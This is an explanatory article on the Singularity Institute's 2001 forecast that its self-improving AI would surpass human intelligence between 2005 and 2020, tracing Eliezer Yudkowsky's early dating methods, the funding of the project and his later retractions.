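# The Singularity Institute's 2001 forecast that its AI would reach transhumanity between 2005 and 2020

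## What the Institute's website said

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that set out in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than any human. Around 2001 it published on its website a guess that it would succeed between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It never built such a machine. In January 2013 the organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that year it turned to mathematical research on AI safety. The guess now comes up mostly in arguments over how far to trust its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the dangers of AI.

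### The Institute and its vocabulary

Yudkowsky founded the Institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. The Singularity Institute's later history describes Yudkowsky as an artificial intelligence researcher and the Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs. Yudkowsky was twenty and had been writing about the project for some years. He had sent a strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000. After the founding he added a notice that much of it "has become obsolete", so the Institute did not necessarily endorse the dates in it.

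The Institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on Form 990, the tax return that American charities file. Timelines records that the Institute kept this wording through 2006 and added the aim of fostering a wider research community only in 2007. In 2001, it meant to write the program itself rather than estimate the field's progress from outside.

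The capitalized term "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work the Institute published on 15 June 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it is advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He required the AI to stay Friendly however much more advanced it became.

"Self-improving" refers to seed AI, the kind of program the Institute planned to build. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a 2001 Foresight Institute notice, Yudkowsky defined it as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The program starts out below human ability, but it can inspect and rewrite its own design. Each rewrite makes it a somewhat better programmer, so it can then make improvements that the previous version could not. The human programmers have to write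 only the seed, not a superhuman mind, which makes the approach attractive to a group of a few people.

In the 2001 book, Yudkowsky compared two lists of assumptions about how quickly the process would run. A cautious futurist would assume a slow takeoff, with "months or years to transhumanity", while someone designing for safety should plan for a hard takeoff, with "weeks or hours to superintelligence". He himself thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

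Transhumanity here means the point at which an AI's intelligence exceeds that of humans, though elsewhere the word usually refers to people who have enhanced themselves. Yudkowsky distinguished it from human equivalence. His early web page *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* has a section headed "Human-equivalence and transhumanity", which discusses a remark by the philosopher Max More about an immediate jump from the first to the second. Superintelligence is a further level beyond transhumanity. If the takeoff is fast, an AI would reach all three levels at close to the same time, so a date for transhumanity is very nearly a date for the other two as well.

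The website's "timescale" was for an event that Yudkowsky thought would have enormous consequences. In the scenario he treated as the default, the first self-modifying transhuman AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The Institute wanted that AI to serve as what he called a Transition Guide, which would develop nanotechnology safely and see humanity through the Singularity.

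The Institute used "Singularity" in a narrower sense than the word has since acquired, to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence by any route. A blog post of April 2004, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), reproduces a definition, apparently the Institute's own, that lists three routes: enhancing the human brain, linking brains directly to computers, and AI. The name rests on an analogy with black holes. Physicists' models break down at the centre of a black hole, and according to the definition, our model of the future likewise breaks down once the future contains minds smarter than ours. The Institute's forecast covered only its own attempt at the third route, AI.

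### The forecast phrase by phrase

The wording that people now argue over comes from quotations made in June 2022. Ben Garfinkel (2022) quoted the core of the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on how much weight Yudkowsky's judgement deserves, and a reader who replied to the essay quoted more of it. The longer version gives the Institute's "best guess for the timescale". The Institute expected that "our final-stage AI will reach transhumanity" at some point from 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The Institute adds that the estimate is "only a guess", as any date for basic research must be, and is "heavily contingent on funding levels".

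The Institute called the forecast "our best guess", and the quoted passage names no author. Garfinkel wrote that the belief was "apparently" Yudkowsky's, which is a fair inference because Yudkowsky was the founder who wrote about AI design. But Garfinkel allowed that somebody else might have written the description of Flare, a programming language the Institute was developing at the time, and the same caution applies to this unsigned page. The Institute gave its central estimate without attaching a probability to it.

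The phrase "our final-stage AI" implies a series of versions, the last of which the Institute expected to pass human level. The Institute was therefore predicting when its own project would finish. If another laboratory had produced a smarter-than-human machine in 2009, that would not have made the forecast true. The seed AI approach had to work, the Institute's design had to be good enough, and a very small organisation had to complete it. Someone could have thought superhuman AI by 2020 quite likely and still have thought the Institute very unlikely to build it.

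According to Timelines, the Institute announced in July 2001 that it had formally launched development of Flare, which it intended as a tool for building the AI. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

The outer range, 2005 to 2020, is wide, running from four to nineteen years after 2001. The passage gives no probability, so readers cannot tell whether the Institute considered a date after 2020 nearly impossible or only less likely than not.

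The narrower guess, 2008 to 2010, falls early in the full range. It begins three years after the range opens and ends ten years before it closes, so the forecast puts the most likely time in the near future but allows for a long delay. This is reasonable for a research project, where delays can be much longer than any time saved. The word "probably" applies to the narrower guess, which makes it the more informative part of the forecast, and it was also the first part to fail. A summary of the forecast needs both ranges, because "by 2020" alone omits the years the Institute thought most likely and "by 2010" alone omits the possibility of delay.

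The second sentence hedges the forecast in two ways. "Only a guess" lowers the confidence a reader should have in the dates without changing them. "Heavily contingent on funding levels" makes the dates conditional on enough money, but the quoted passage doesn't specify how much, so nobody can check whether the condition was met. A defender could always reply, with some justification, that the funds never came. The Institute began to accept donations only on 8 April 2001, and Timelines records that as late as the winter of 2005–06 it was running a drive in which the investor Peter Thiel matched gifts up to $100,000.

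But the funding clause implies that a lack of money was the main thing keeping the Institute from building a transhuman AI. Apart from the general remark about basic research, nothing in the passage allows for the possibility that the design was wrong, in which case more money would only have made the project fail sooner.

### When the passage was online

Garfinkel placed the forecast "in 2001, and possibly later". His essay doesn't give the web page's title or an exact date, so the earliest and latest possible dates have to come from other records.

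The Institute did not exist before 27 July 2000, and the Wayback Machine, the public archive of old web pages, first captured its site on 14 September of that year. Those dates mark the early end of the period, and a thorough overhaul of the site marks the late end. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, told a mailing list on 1 October 2002 that a large amount of new material had just gone live, including an FAQ and twelve short articles on subjects such as seed AI and AI as a strategy for reaching the Singularity. Two new pages replaced "An Introduction to the Singularity", which he called "now-outdated" and which the Institute had taken offline.

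The notice gives no evidence that the forecast was on the retired page or was removed with it, and older pages may well have stayed online after the upgrade. The overhaul is a likely date for the passage's removal, but not a confirmed one. An archived copy would show only that a text was online on the day of the capture, and the Institute could have written it months earlier.

According to the definition in the 2004 blog post, humanity would become capable of creating smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades". This prediction is about humanity at large, so it neither replaces nor withdraws the forecast about the Institute's own AI. It also names no years and is much harder to get wrong.

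### How the wording has changed

Garfinkel's essay shortens the passage. His quotation leaves out both hedges, and the heading above it describes a prediction that Yudkowsky's team "had a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with roughly human breadth of ability, which is a lower bar than transhumanity. "Before 2010" is also a tighter deadline than "around 2008 or 2010". The heading is defensible as a summary, and the quotation beneath it gives the full range of years, but people who read only the heading get a firmer and earlier forecast than the Institute published.

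An online list of failed AI predictions, current in 2026, goes much further and prints a different sentence inside the record of the forecast.

| | Quotations of 2022 | List of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is guessing | "Our best guess" | "I would guess" |
| The event | "our final-stage AI will reach transhumanity" | "our final stage of seed AI, going critical" |
| The years | 2005 to 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The same |
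| Hedges | "only a guess"; "heavily contingent on funding levels" | Only the opening "I would guess" |
| Stated origin | The Institute, around 2001 | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, by way of Garfinkel's essay |

The serious change is in the event being forecast. "Going critical" is a metaphor from nuclear physics, where it means that a chain reaction has become self-sustaining. For a seed AI, it would naturally mean that self-improvement continues without human help, which need not be when the AI overtakes people. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky told designers to assume that a self-modifying system could begin an open-ended build-up of complexity "without general intelligence", which puts the critical point well below human level. Under a hard takeoff, the gap between the two events might last only weeks, so the dates would hardly change, but under a slow one the two sentences are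 different forecasts.

The list also gives 2010 as the single predicted year of arrival, although its explanation notes that nothing had happened by 2020 either.

Garfinkel's essay, the stated source for the "going critical" sentence, does not contain that wording or mention *Creating Friendly AI*. The book's section on seed AI and the Singularity, the natural place for such a forecast, describes the takeoff but gives no dates. However, the book is more than 270 pages long and includes a chapter on policy, a set of frequently asked questions and a glossary of over forty pages, so the sentence could be elsewhere in it. Yudkowsky may also have written it in another document of the period, as a second version of the same guess. The evidence in the list does not support the attribution, but the attribution has not been shown to be false.

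## Where the dates came from

The Institute's forecast, as quoted, includes no derivation. But Yudkowsky had been putting dates on the Singularity since 1996, and his essays and emails show much of how he reached 2005, 2008, 2010 and 2020. He sent many of the emails to the Extropians list, a forum for people who hoped technology would let humans overcome their biological limits. The years below include both forecasts, the dates he thought likely, and targets, the dates by which he wanted the work finished.

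| When | Years given | What they referred to | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2021 | Computer hardware matches the human brain | Forecast |
| October 1997 | 2008 | "Most probable" year of the Singularity | Forecast, half playful |
| September 1999 | 2020 | AI built by others, without him | Forecast |
| September 1999 | 2005 | When he would like it done | Target |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | Seed AI starts running | Hope |
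| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Completion of his plan | Target |
| January 2001 | 2008, moved from 2025; range up to 2020 | The Singularity | Forecast |
| October 2001 | 2005–2020 | Nine-tenths of the probability | Forecast |
| 22 January 2002 | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | The Singularity | Forecast |

### The early estimates

The 2021 date comes from Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* dates the essay to 1996 and describes its method as hardware extrapolation plus a simple model of self-improving hardware. The list cites version 1.2.5, so the 2021 date may come from a later revision and not the first version, which Timelines dates to 18 November 1996.

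The model starts from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. If machines as intelligent as people take over the research, the first doubling still takes them two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches four years, after which the model breaks down. Yudkowsky used the current speed of computers, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to calculate that hardware would match the brain in 2021. The accelerating doublings would then follow over the next four years. The calculation also assumes that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

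A year later, Yudkowsky (1997) used a different method and got a much earlier date. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, he noted that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, one year closer for every year that passed. In 1995 the Singularity was 25 years off and the gap was closing by two years every year, so it would reach zero after twelve and a half years, around 2008. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet" and found it "strangely compelling".

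Hal Finney, another subscriber, doubted that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035, and pointed out that AI had been 20 to 30 years away since the 1950s. Yudkowsky replied from memory that the roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated 2035 in about 1980, or possibly 1984. A line through two points is weak evidence, especially when one of them is half remembered. Still, 2008 was already Yudkowsky's "most probable" year in 1997, before he had given any of the reasons he later offered for it.

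By 1999 Yudkowsky was separating what he expected from what he wanted. When someone on the list asked where his figure of 2020 came from, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, answered that AI researchers would need that long "if I'm not running things", but that he would *like* to have it done by 2005. In June 1999 he had begun drafting a plan to do so. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*, made the distinction more generally, writing that a futurist "sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals". He used "Singularitarian" to mean someone who works to bring the Singularity about.

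### The nanotechnology deadline

*The Plan to Singularity* was a strategy document from January 2000. Yudkowsky (2000) announced it in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, writing, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." The document itself adds that 2005 would be preferable and that the target "is not the most likely date". Its appendix justifies the target with an argument that is mostly about a technology other than AI.

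Yudkowsky dated each technology in what he called CRNS time, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and nobody intervened. He also assumed for each date that none of the other technologies on his list had arrived first, since nanotechnology, for example, would provide much faster computers and so make AI arrive sooner.

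By nanotechnology he meant machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He started from a 1995 prediction by Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, that it would arrive in 2015. After adjusting for later news, he gave it a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 50% chance by 2012. He then moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier because of reports of further breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040.

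Yudkowsky projected that if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive about ten years before AI. His projection ended "with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He thought powerful organisations would race to develop the military applications, keep them from everyone else, and immediately use them for blackmail or attack. He also thought these weapons would lack the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons, which had helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war.

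A transhuman AI could prevent this if it was powerful enough and came first. Yudkowsky judged that AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so it could plausibly arrive ten years sooner. He ruled out uploading because it would have had to arrive thirty years sooner, and he thought it was harder to speed up. That left a plan to bring AI forward from 2020 to 2010 at the latest.

Finishing the AI in 2005 was better because, if nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, an AI finished in 2010 would have had only about an even chance of being in time. Elsewhere in the document, he wrote that the real deadline might be closer to 2005 and called the prospect of meeting it "damned tenuous".

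The 2010 target is therefore a forecast about nanotechnology, based mainly on when AI would be needed rather than when it was likely to arrive. The argument also depends heavily on its least developed step. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it difficult to picture the specific descent into war, and he left the explanation of where his CRNS numbers came from for a possible later page.

The three main dates in the plan line up well with the forecast on the Institute's website:

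| Year | In the plan | In the website's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Preferred target | Start of the range |
| 2010 | Target | Later of the two most likely years |
| 2020 | CRNS date for AI | End of the range |

On this reading, the website's range ran from the best case to the year in which AI would have arrived without the Institute. But the match is an inference. Yudkowsky published the plan nearly seven months before the Institute existed, and Timelines records that he marked large parts of it obsolete on 1 September 2000. Nothing in the plan corresponds to 2008. Most of the dates are also round numbers, which can easily match by chance, and when Yudkowsky explained his forecast in 2001, he gave other reasons.

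### Why a small team could do it

In the first version of the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project to build on the money it could realistically raise. He wanted to release an AI framework as open-source software, show businesses that it made programming cheaper, and let an industry grow around it. The technological timeline had fourteen steps, from a first version of a programming language to "Transcendence".

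Within a year he had dropped most of this. In a notice he added to the plan after the Institute's founding, he wrote that a private team would now build the seed AI in three stages. The phrase "our final-stage AI" in the website's forecast probably comes from these stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might let a team build one with fewer resources. He kept the industry strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he now thought.

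Yudkowsky set out the improved understanding in the second version of his design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", first published in 1998. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the new version on 18 May 2000 with the line "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", and said that what he had published was "only the beginning".

The design was for a mind made of modules, each specialised in one domain. Each module had to represent its domain in data structures, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent designs that achieve the goal. The most important module was for computer code. People have a visual cortex but nothing comparable for source code, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" would work naturally with code, and because the AI is itself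 made of code, it could then work on itself.

Yudkowsky's evidence that a seed AI could work was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko combined general rules of thumb with models of particular domains, could improve itself to some extent, and had produced results in areas from game-playing to computer chip design. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and the only attempt so far at a true artificial mind. He found the lack of other attempts "oddly comforting", because it meant there was "no long history of failure to contend with".

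This count is generous because it sets aside several decades of AI research as attempts at something else, leaving a sample of one. Eurisko had also got stuck. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, Yudkowsky wrote that its great acknowledged lack was that it couldn't program new domains for itself, and he accepted it as a precedent for an AI stalling at that point. He suggested that this was the last bottleneck before Transcendence, but called the claim "just a guess" and attached "no great force" to it. The case for a small team depended on that guess being roughly right, because human programmers would have to get the AI past any further bottlenecks.

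### The move to 2008

In January 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that his date for the Singularity had "moved from 2025 to 2008". In *What's in store for 2008?*, Jim Fehlinger (2001) quoted the remark, recalled an even earlier estimate of 2035, and asked what the new date was based on. He was sympathetic but did not believe the 2008 date. He expected the technology of that year to be "too crude and macro-scale" to support intelligence, even if someone connected every computer on the planet.

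Yudkowsky (2001) replied the same day, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, that his main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", meaning a cluster of ordinary computers linked to work as one. He said he had previously imagined the whole human race networking its computers to build the AI.

Yudkowsky (1999) had written out a scenario much like that one in *>H: The next 100 months*. In its "hoped-for timeline", the world donates its spare computing power to the Institute for a day. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008, begins wholesale self-modification at nine in the morning, and brings about the Singularity by two in the afternoon. He later gave up this scenario in favour of the cluster, which made the project much cheaper. The date he hoped for was still 2008, and his forecast moved to that year.

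His second reason was that he had lowered his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence. Neurons are slow, working at around 200 cycles per second, and he had concluded that the brain uses so many of them mainly to do work that a fast processor could do one step at a time. This cut his estimate by "three or four orders of magnitude", from 10^17 operations per second, available in 2025, to 10^13 or 10^14. At one doubling every two years, that would bring 2025 forward by about 20 to 27 years, to between 1998 and 2005. If he was right about neurons, hardware would hardly be an obstacle, and the forecast date would depend almost entirely on the software.

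The other two reasons mix forecast and target. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI. Faster nanotechnology would bring better computers, which makes early AI more likely, but it also moved the plan's deadline closer. Finally, he said he had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security and had started asking how soon he had to act on anything he hoped to get done before the Singularity. The new question is sensible for planning, but its answer is an early date that one cannot safely ignore, which can be well before the most likely date. He told Fehlinger to keep paying the mortgage, because "the range still goes up to 2020".

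Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked to see the project plans, the funding and the evidence. Yudkowsky (2001) replied the next day, in another *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, that he had claimed only to think he knew how to do it, not to have written it down. By his account, seven years before the date he had just given, the Institute still needed tax-exempt status, then a design detailed enough for engineers to start on, then money, and then "highly intelligent engineers" willing to be hired. On peer review of the argument about neurons, he said his only responsibility was to make his best guess from the best argument available.

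Flare, a programming language, was the only software the Institute formally started. Yudkowsky wanted it to represent both programs and data in XML, a format that is easy to annotate. The full version would represent a program's running state the same way. He thought this was closer to how people think, because they constantly attach notes to things. In the plan, he said he had about half a megabyte of design notes but no publishable description, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". Development began under Dmitriy Myshkin in July 2001, and the Institute cancelled the project in 2003.

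The cancellation did not by itself rule out the AI. Yudkowsky had written that the first version of Flare was not on the critical path, and that early AI work could use an existing language, Python. But he had called anything less than the full language "a hack as far as doing AI is concerned". By 2003, two years before the earliest date in its forecast, the Institute had given up the easiest and most conventional project on the original timeline.

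### The money

The forecast depended on funding. In the plan, Yudkowsky estimated that the Institute needed around $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. The money would pay for two programmers, one working on Flare and the other, Yudkowsky himself, on the AI. With no money, part-time volunteers could still begin, he wrote, "but it's going to be pretty slow".

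He wrote that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, and that even a couple of dozen staff might not do so by 2005 or 2010, although they probably would with unlimited time. The first $100,000 was meant to create an organisation that could attract more money.

Yudkowsky named a far larger sum in a passage that a reader of the rationality forum LessWrong later attributed to the 2001 version of "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote that he would like the Singularity to occur in 2005, and thought he would have "a reasonable chance" of achieving it through AI if someone gave him $100 million a year. That is a thousand times the annual spending in the plan's three-year budget. He did not estimate the cost of achieving it in 2008, the year that mattered most to the forecast.

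### How the range was widened

The clearest statement that 2005 to 2020 was a forecast came in October 2001. A subscriber had joked that people who predict the Singularity for 2040 or 2050 will be safely in a home for the elderly when it fails to happen. In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that fear of embarrassment leads people to plan for 2040 "when 2005-2020 covers nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". He would extend the range only to 2025 if there were no organised drive for the Singularity. He called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" unless there was a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology, but accepted that he might be wrong.

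These dates were somewhat early even by the standards of his own circle. According to the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Singularitarians' answers "all fall between now and somewhere around 2030".

The October message gives a probability, which the website does not, but it is the probability of a Singularity brought about by anyone, not specifically by the Institute's AI. Using the same years for both forecasts makes sense only if he expected the Institute to be first, or if he was estimating when it would succeed, assuming that it did.

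The message also shows how much more confident he had become. In 2000 his best guess was that AI would arrive in 2020 if nobody intervened. By October 2001 he put nearly all of the probability before 2025, even without an organised effort, which moved 2020 from the middle of his expectations to near the late end.

On 22 January 2002 a correspondent asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether his dates had changed. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: When Singularity?*, "Currently it's 2005-2020, with the more likely range being 2008-2015."

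Yudkowsky later recalled that a few years earlier he would have said 2005 to 2020. He had started with his "real guess", around 2008 to 2015, and widened it until the Singularity did not seem very likely to fall outside the range. The recollection is known from a reader who found it through Google and quoted it in the comments under Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), a LessWrong post in circulation by 1 December 2009. Its original source and exact date are unclear, but Yudkowsky must have written it some time after January 2002, when 2005 to 2020 was still his current estimate.

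The message of January 2002 contains the same two ranges, so the recollection is probably accurate. It explains 2005 and 2020 differently from the derivation from the plan, as the result of widening a guess by three years at one end and five at the other. Both explanations could be partly true, since someone who had spent two years writing about 2005 and 2020 might well stop widening his guess when he reached those dates. In either case, the outer dates were not an independent check on the inner ones, so if the real guess was far too early, the range around it would be too early as well.

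It is less clear whether 2008 was a forecast or a target. On the Extropians list it was a forecast, and the website gave "around 2008 or 2010" as part of a best guess. But in the passage about the hundred million dollars, apparently from the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date", and that the Institute "would like to finish up in 2008 or so".

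## What Yudkowsky later said about his early forecasts

Yudkowsky has since disowned most of what he wrote in those years, usually in general terms and without mentioning dates. He has been more specific about the moral views behind the plan and his hurry to carry it out. In December 2021, he quoted one of his old forecast dates and conceded that it was wrong.

### The notices on his website

Yudkowsky's home page tells visitors to regard anything "from 2001 or earlier" as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." This disclaimer covers the Institute's forecast, which dates from around 2001, if he wrote the unsigned page. His list message of 22 January 2002, three weeks after the cutoff, repeats the range of 2005 to 2020.

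Taken literally, the notice would mean that Yudkowsky rejects the range as stated in December but stands by it as stated in January, which he can't have meant. On another page of the same site, he sets the cutoff a year later and calls everything he dated "2002 or earlier" completely obsolete, which includes the January message. The boundary was always approximate, since in an older wording of the home page, apparently from before September 2008, he described 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call".

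In the notices, he rejects his moral philosophy, his AI designs and his forecasts without giving reasons. Once 2010 had passed, nobody could still believe that AI would probably arrive by then, so rejecting the forecast means little unless he also rejected the reasoning behind it. He has not given up the general expectation that AI is coming soon. On both pages he writes that technology may break the upper limit on intelligence "very shortly – on a historical scale, that is".

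Yudkowsky still thinks "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter he wrote in 2002, offers a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, but he no longer considers its theory useful for building an AI from scratch. In January 2001, his main reason for expecting the Singularity in 2008 was that he believed he knew how to build the AI. If his 2002 theory was not useful for that, his ideas from a year earlier were probably not useful either, so his main reason for the date was probably wrong.

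### The mistake he described in 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky described his early errors in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, which later moved to LessWrong. The LessWrong Wiki page *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* lists eleven of the posts and places the events between about 2000 and 2003. He refers to his past selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001".

His central mistake, as he explains in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, was about morality. He had assumed that a superintelligence would work out what is right and then do it. He had got there by an argument about expected utility, which is the value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, the expected utility of an action is

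p × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term, for the case where life has no meaning, is zero whatever anyone does, so Yudkowsky concluded that people should always act as if life has a meaning. He argued that humans had failed to discover that meaning and needed a superintelligence to find it for them. To those who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity, he replied that either this was the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case there was no moral reason not to build the machine.

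The argument leaves out the possibility of a machine that fully understands what people mean by "right" but has no motive to act on it. Yudkowsky later saw that he had imagined "should" as a force that would compel any mind that understood it. He also saw that the argument didn't depend on the value being zero, because if every outcome were worth 100, the second term would still be the same for every action.

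This moral error affected the schedule, because if any superintelligence would turn out to be good, delay would have no benefit and the builders would need no time for safety work. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky writes that his whole idea between 1996 and 2000 was to get a superintelligence "as fast as possible", using anything that looked as if it might work and preferably trying every approach at once.

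His recollections also suggest that he was already in a hurry to build AI before he adopted the nanotechnology deadline behind the 2010 target. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls a debate from about 1997 or 1998 in which fellow enthusiasts claimed that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. He pointed out that a diamond wall would not withstand a nuclear weapon, and by the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that humanity's survival was at risk. He decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would come before nanotechnology. He had already been planning this, he writes, "but now, with a different reason". If he remembers correctly, the plan's subtraction of one date from another explains less about where 2010 came from than it seems to.

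By 2001 Yudkowsky had begun to treat Friendly AI as a precaution in case his moral theory was wrong. He dropped the idea of an open-source crash programme but still planned to work at the same pace. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action*, he sums up his attitude at the time as "The clock is ticking" and says the Institute was to start coding as soon as it had enough money. The Institute's forecast was also conditional on funding. Looking back, he thinks he should have said that he didn't know how to do it and that the project wasn't ready for coding. This is the closest he comes in these posts to retracting the forecast, because he no longer believes that money was the main thing missing.

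In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes what changed his mind. While trying to write a science fiction story about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without a mind choosing the steps, he compared the effect with natural selection and human intelligence. He saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. The outcome depends on the process's goal, and making the process more powerful does not improve that goal. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

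In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates this judgement of the old design to late 2002, though he says elsewhere that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the years. He realised that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet." This was hard, he writes, because people in the field respect someone who is ready to write code and is only waiting for funding. The Institute had presented itself in much that way in 2001.

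In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Shane Legg said he thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that tackled Friendliness first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that people can see what the problem requires only if they turn away from "your rivals and the ticking clock". He now refused to let a deadline shape the work, whereas in January 2000 he had worked backwards from the year by which the world needed an AI.

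We can't tell from any of this whether he thought 2008 had been a sensible forecast. He published these posts in 2008, a year the Institute had once considered among the most likely, but he doesn't mention the forecast in his accounts of the moral error, the race with nanotechnology and the decision to stop. He does write in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he had been wrong to think that "saying 'best guess' excused anything", but he was writing about the danger of building a superintelligence on vague concepts, not about the Institute's "best guess for the timescale".

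*My Best and Worst Mistake* is more relevant to how Yudkowsky reached his dates. He recalls writing off academic AI as "a sick, dead field" after reading too few books on it, and the wrong ones. He now thinks he was mistaken. In 2000, that low opinion let him find the lack of serious attempts at a true mind "oddly comforting". Someone who took the field's decades of work seriously would have had more reason to expect slow progress.

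### The Institute's changing mission

The Institute was slower to change its stated aim. Timelines traces the wording through its tax returns:

| Years | Opening of the mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
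| 2013–2015 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

Under the last version, somebody else may create the AI. The Institute's own tasks are research, raising awareness and giving advice, followed by building a superhuman AI "as necessary". The statements show the Institute retreating from building the AI, but none of them includes a date for its arrival.

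The Institute's activities lagged behind Yudkowsky's change of mind, as did the wording on its tax form, which an organisation can easily leave out of date. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book on rationality. In 2008, the year of his posts about having to stop, it gave a grant to help found OpenCog, a software project aimed at general AI and led by the Institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel.

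In 2001 the Institute gave its own best guess. Its approach to forecasting had changed more clearly by 2009, when it launched The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could build their own mathematically consistent model of how advanced technology would affect civilization over the next hundred years.

### The 2021 dialogue

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) revisited his early predictions while criticizing other people's forecasts of when AI will arrive, specifically those based on the estimated computing power of a brain or some other biological process. He wrote the piece as a set of imaginary conversations, in which a character called Humbali constantly demands more humility. He also paraphrased Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, who had read a draft.

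Muehlhauser brings up the AI predictions Yudkowsky once made as a "teenaged futurist". Yudkowsky would rather not argue from that case, but he agrees that it's fair to acknowledge it. He then quotes his 1999 forecast, in which his "most realistic estimate" for a seed AI's transcendence was 2020, with a nanotechnological war before 2015.

Yudkowsky concedes that his younger self was "plainly and simply wrong" and that the thinking behind the dates was "basically bad". This goes further than the website notices, because he rejects the method as well as the dates. He still admires his younger self for naming a year, because that made the mistake noticeable, whereas a wide, respectable-looking probability distribution centred on the same year would have hidden it.

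But 2020 is a lenient example, because it was the last year in the Institute's range, a decade after the years the Institute considered most likely, 2008 to 2010. The forecast also depended on the Institute's own ability to build the AI, which the quoted estimate does not mention.

Humbali complains that the futurist gave no probability distribution. Yudkowsky answers that "almost nobody" did so in 1999 and that it's unreasonable to expect a nineteen-year-old to have perfected the standards of a later period. This is a fair defence of one sentence from 1999, but it doesn't cover much of what followed. In his plan of January 2000 he gave probabilities for when nanotechnology would arrive, and in October 2001 he did the same for the Singularity. By the time of the Institute's forecast, he knew how to assign a probability to a range of years and was willing to assign a high one.

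Yudkowsky refuses to argue from his own failure that nobody else could have done better. He dislikes people who argue this way, and he considers the argument, which he calls the "Argument From Reckless Youth", invalid. He is right that one teenager's bad forecast is weak evidence about what forecasters in general can do, so his case against predicting when AI will arrive needs other support.

### Why he avoids naming years

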